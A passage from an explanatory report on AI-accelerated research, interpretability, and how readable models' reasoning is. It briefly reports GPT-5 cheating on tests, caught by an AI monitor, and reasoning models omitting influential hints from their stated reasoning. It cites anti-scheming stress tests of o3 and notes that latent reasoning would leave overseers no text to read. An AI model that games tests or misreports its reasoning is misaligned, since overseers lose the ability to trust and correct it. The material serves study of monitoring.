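AI may now be speeding up the search for better software. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal data. METR found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

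According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate concerns the pace of progress on easily checked tasks and doesn't show how many transistors a given ability needs. Still, if it is roughly right, the best known arrangement for a fixed machine will approach the best possible one faster than it used to.

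### Opaque or incomprehensible?

Engineers completely understand the design of a language model, and a competent programmer can write a small one in a few hundred lines of code. But nobody chose the individual parameters, and nobody can tell why a model gave a particular answer just by reading a list of a trillion numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out the reasons.

Researchers who study an AI model can read every number in it, change any of them and run the same prompt again, whereas neuroscientists can record only a tiny part of a living brain. The researchers can also slow the model down, copy it and undo their changes.

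Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing part of the network with 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "grab it". The researchers then traced how features influenced one another as the model answered. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". The answer changed to "Sacramento" when they swapped in features for California.

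To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, while the other calculated its last digit, 5. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human text, separately from learning its own method.

These are real explanations, since the researchers could use them to predict what would happen when they interfered with the network, but they are far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only part of what the network did. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours.

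There is no agreed measure of how much of a model remains unexplained, but there are rough indications. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) broke GPT-4's activity down into 16 million features. When they replaced that activity with a reconstruction made only from those features, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of its computation. The features therefore missed something that took most of the training to learn.

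A person would need 250 working years to look at each of 30 million features for one minute. That is a large but not absurd amount of work, and AI can already write labels for features, which people then check. Interactions between features are harder to study, because 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs. Most pairs presumably never matter. The answer to this report's question depends largely on whether the pairs that do matter fall into patterns people can learn, and interpretability research is not yet advanced enough for us to know.

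Developers could also build models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small models with nearly all their parameters fixed at zero. The few remaining connections formed circuits that people could follow from start to finish, such as one that determines whether a string in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. These models required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. With 10^14 transistors, needing that much extra computation could leave a model well short of human ability when an ordinary one would exceed it, although better methods might reduce the difference.

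### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is much easier for people to read than parameters. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found many cases of cheating on tests. In 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn learned about their models' research habits by reading transcripts. For example, one model given extra time to think often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop early.

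A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) examined cases where a hint added to an exam question had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The wording can also be hard to interpret. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) quotes passages in which OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "watchers" and "overshadow" in unusual ways.

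For long problems, though, a model can't easily keep its reasoning out of the text. Information moves only upwards through the layers as the model produces a token. To send a result back to the first layer, the model has to write it as a token and read it again. A calculation with thousands of steps, each depending on the one before, won't fit in a hundred layers, so some intermediate results have to appear in the text. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each token can carry about 17 bits, all of them visible to people.

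Developers could remove this bottleneck by feeding a model's final list of numbers straight back into its first layer without turning it into a word, as Hao and colleagues at Meta did in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). A list of 7,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 112,000 bits, more than 6,000 times as much as a token. Such a model might do more thinking with the same transistors, but people would have to work out what the numbers meant because there would be no text to read.
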